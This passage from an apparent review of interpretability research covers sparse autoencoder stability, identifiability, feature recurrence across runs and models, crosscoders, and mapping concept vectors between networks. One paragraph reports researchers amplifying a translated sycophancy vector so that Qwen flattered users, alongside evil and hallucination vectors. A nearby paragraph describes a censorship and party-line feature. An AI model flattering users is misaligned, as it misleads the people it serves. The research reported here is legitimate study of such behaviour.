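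Training with this dictionary took about ten times as long per token as training a Top-K SAE, and computing codes for new text took about 22 times as long. All four models were small.

*Beyond SAEs* also offers some evidence that stability is worth pursuing. On artificial data with known features, methods whose dictionaries agreed more between runs also recovered the true directions better (a correlation of 0.90). Stability is only indirect evidence that a method has found the true directions, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

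### When features are identifiable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) asked when separate training runs must produce the same result. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features.

Both parts of this definition are necessary because two SAEs can have the same dictionary but different codes. For example, the small SAE dictionary with three directions allowed two exact codes for the activation (3, 4), which were (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5). One SAE's encoder could produce the first code and another's the second. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a known dictionary determines the code from whether the data determine the dictionary.

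When reconstruction is perfect, an activation has only one code with at most k active features if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent. If two different codes of this kind produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which independence rules out. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a result that a Top-K SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error would meet this condition.

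Real SAEs always leave some error, and then independence isn't enough. Two directions one degree apart are independent, but a tiny error is enough to confuse them. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, called restricted isometry, which requires

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for some small δ, where f is a sparse code and D is the dictionary. For example, let two features have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The code (1, −1), which is the difference between using only the first feature and using only the second, has a squared length of 2. The matching difference in activation has a squared length of only 0.2, so the condition fails unless δ is at least 0.9. Confusing the two features would barely affect the reconstruction.

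Checking every possible combination of features is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that arise from pairs of codes in the data. They prove that, under this condition, an SAE is nearly identifiable if its reconstruction error is low and its features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

A Top-K SAE was modified in three ways. The first change lets features have negative strengths, so that opposite concepts can share one direction. The second adds a penalty based on restricted isometry, and the third adds an encoder that refines its code over several steps. Each row of the table includes the changes above it. Code overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the sets of active features, averaged over inputs.

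| SAE for Pythia-160M | Average cosine similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the isometry penalty | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the multi-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On Pythia, the whole gain came from negative penalty strengths. The penalty that follows from the theorem made the codes less consistent there, but on DINOv2 it raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. The multi-step encoder made runs agree almost perfectly on one kind of artificial data, but on both real networks it did worse than the original Top-K SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. It's also possible that, unlike the artificial data, real activations aren't exact sparse sums of features.

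Gains from different papers are hard to compare. For DINOv2, the ordinary Top-K SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 in Fel and colleagues' experiments and 0.84 in Nelson and colleagues' experiments. That difference is larger than any gain in the table. Fel's SAE had 2,000 features with about 200 active at a time, Nelson's had 4,096 with 40 active, and the training procedures also differed. *Beyond SAEs* reports that its researchers couldn't get stable enough results from archetypal SAEs to include them in the comparison.

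### Common features recur first

Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for why some features recur and others do not. Under their uniqueness theorem, a model has only one efficient dictionary, whose features they call atomic. Their "recovery principle" extends the theorem to dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature. If the sparsity is right, a larger dictionary should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. The proof guarantees recovery only for features that are common enough compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary.

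Researchers tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data, the overlap was at most 15%.

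This fits with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries share a smaller percentage of their features. A larger dictionary can share more features in total and still share a lower percentage of its features, because most of the added features are rare. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active features tended to appear in every run and the rarest in only one, although the pattern in between was less clear.

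For chess, this suggests that recurrence is the least reliable test for the concepts Schut and colleagues most wanted to find. An unusual plan that matters in one position out of thousands would be among the last features to appear in other models, even if the network uses it.

### Features shared by different models

Estimates of how many features two models share vary widely, largely because researchers judge sharing in different ways. Peng and colleagues compared 131,072-feature SAEs from their two models by correlating the features' activations on the same texts. About 11,000 features, or 8%, matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000, or 21%, matched at 0.5. The shared features included mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant.

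*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure, with 99.98% of 12,288 features in Mamba-130m, a state-space model, aligned with a feature in Pythia-70m, a transformer. A transformer can access every earlier token, while a state-space model compresses earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. The paper counts a Mamba feature as aligned if its highest Jaccard similarity with any Pythia feature, measured over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, is above 0.35.

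This is weak evidence that the two models share features. The best matches ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing that range. Even at 0.41, if two features were equally common, each would be active on only 58% of the tokens where the other is. In the four-position example, f and h reach 0.33 though they are negatively correlated. Two unrelated features would reach 0.35 by chance if each were active on about 52% of tokens. SAE features should be much sparser than that, but only a random baseline could rule out chance matches, and the study has none. Several Mamba features could also have the same Pythia partner, and the Pythia dictionary was more than twice as large. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and the difference in size. They also cite a study by Wang and colleagues that used correlations and found broad similarity between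 Mamba and Pythia, which better supports the same conclusion.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary on several models at once, instead of matching features afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three image networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one code. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen network turns its activations into a code, and all three decoders are trained to reconstruct their own networks' activations from it. Each feature in the code therefore has a direction in each network's activation space.

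The shared features ranged from colours and curves to animal haunches and faces in crowds. The more universal features also tended to be more important for reconstructing the activations. DINOv2 had some features of its own. To compare how the networks represent a feature, Thasarathan and colleagues generated, for each network, an image that activated the feature as strongly as possible. The training rewards codes that work for every network, so the amount of sharing partly reflects the method.

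Crosscoders have the same bias. A crosscoder combines the scores from two models' encoders into one code, then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder. Researchers judge whether a feature is shared by comparing the lengths of its two decoder directions:

length in model A / (length in model A + length in model B)

A feature with a length of 1.8 in model A and 0.2 in model B scores 0.9, so it belongs mostly to model A. A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used this score to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Even the 500 most Llama-specific features scored only 0.89 on average.

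To find features that belong to only one model, researchers built a version that reserves some features for each model and prevents them from helping to reconstruct the other. They chose to reserve 5% of the features, so the remaining 95% does not measure how much the models share. On artificial data, the new version found more of the truly exclusive features but also produced more false ones.

They then tested, without the crosscoder, whether the reserved features were exclusive to one model. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each feature, and amplified the feature in both models. Another language model rated how similar the effects were. The reserved features received the highest exclusivity rating more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. One Qwen feature controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese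 Communist Party's positions, and a Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. These features affect what their models write, so a feature that doesn't recur in another model isn't necessarily an artefact.

### Mapping a concept vector to another model

The same tools can carry a single concept vector between models. The most direct method is to fit a linear map T that predicts one model's activation from the other's for the same input. T can be applied directly to a direction that is added to activations, but a vector used for scoring needs a different conversion. Suppose the second network doubles the first coordinate of the first network's activations, so that (z₁, z₂) becomes (2z₁, z₂). The concept vector (1, 1) gives a score of z₁ + z₂ in the first network. Applying T to it gives (2, 1), which scores 4z₁ + z₂ in the second and may rank positions differently. The vector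 (0.5, 1) keeps the original scores. In general, the new scoring vector w must satisfy Tᵀw = v, where v is the original.

When a concept recurs in another model, its vector there will usually not be sparse in the neuron basis, because a concept that depends on three neurons in one network may involve thousands in another.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used their crosscoder to translate vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic (flattering) behaviour from Llama to Qwen. For each vector, they found the closest shared features and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to closer ones. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so the crosscoder didn't already contain them as single features. Amplifying the translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as Llama had. This evidence comes from sample replies, so it shows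 that a translation can work but doesn't measure how much of the original concept it keeps.

### What recurrence adds to teachability

A recurrence test can check whether the vector representing a concept still ranks lines of play correctly after researchers map it from one AlphaZero network to another trained from different random weights. If it does, the vector is unlikely to be a quirk of the first network. The teachability test can't show this because it only measures a student's moves, which may improve because of something else the prototypes have in common.

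Finding a concept in many models doesn't show that it is useful or minimal. Features for punctuation could appear in every language model without teaching people anything. Absorption could also recur, because the same sparsity penalty favors merging features in every SAE trained with it. A concept found in many networks may also be one that people already know.

A concept unique to one very strong network could still be teachable, though it would fail a test of whether it appears in other models. Schut and colleagues required that their student network find few of the right moves before training, so they were looking for concepts that weaker networks lacked or couldn't yet use. Requiring a concept to appear in those networks too would exclude concepts they were looking for.

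Recurrence would be more informative as a measure of what teaching changed. Researchers could map AlphaZero's concept vector to the student's latent space before and after training on the prototypes, fitting the map on ordinary positions each time. If the mapped vector ranked new lines of play correctly only after training, the student would probably have learned to represent the concept. If it also ranked them correctly before training, the student would already have had the concept and learned only to act on it.
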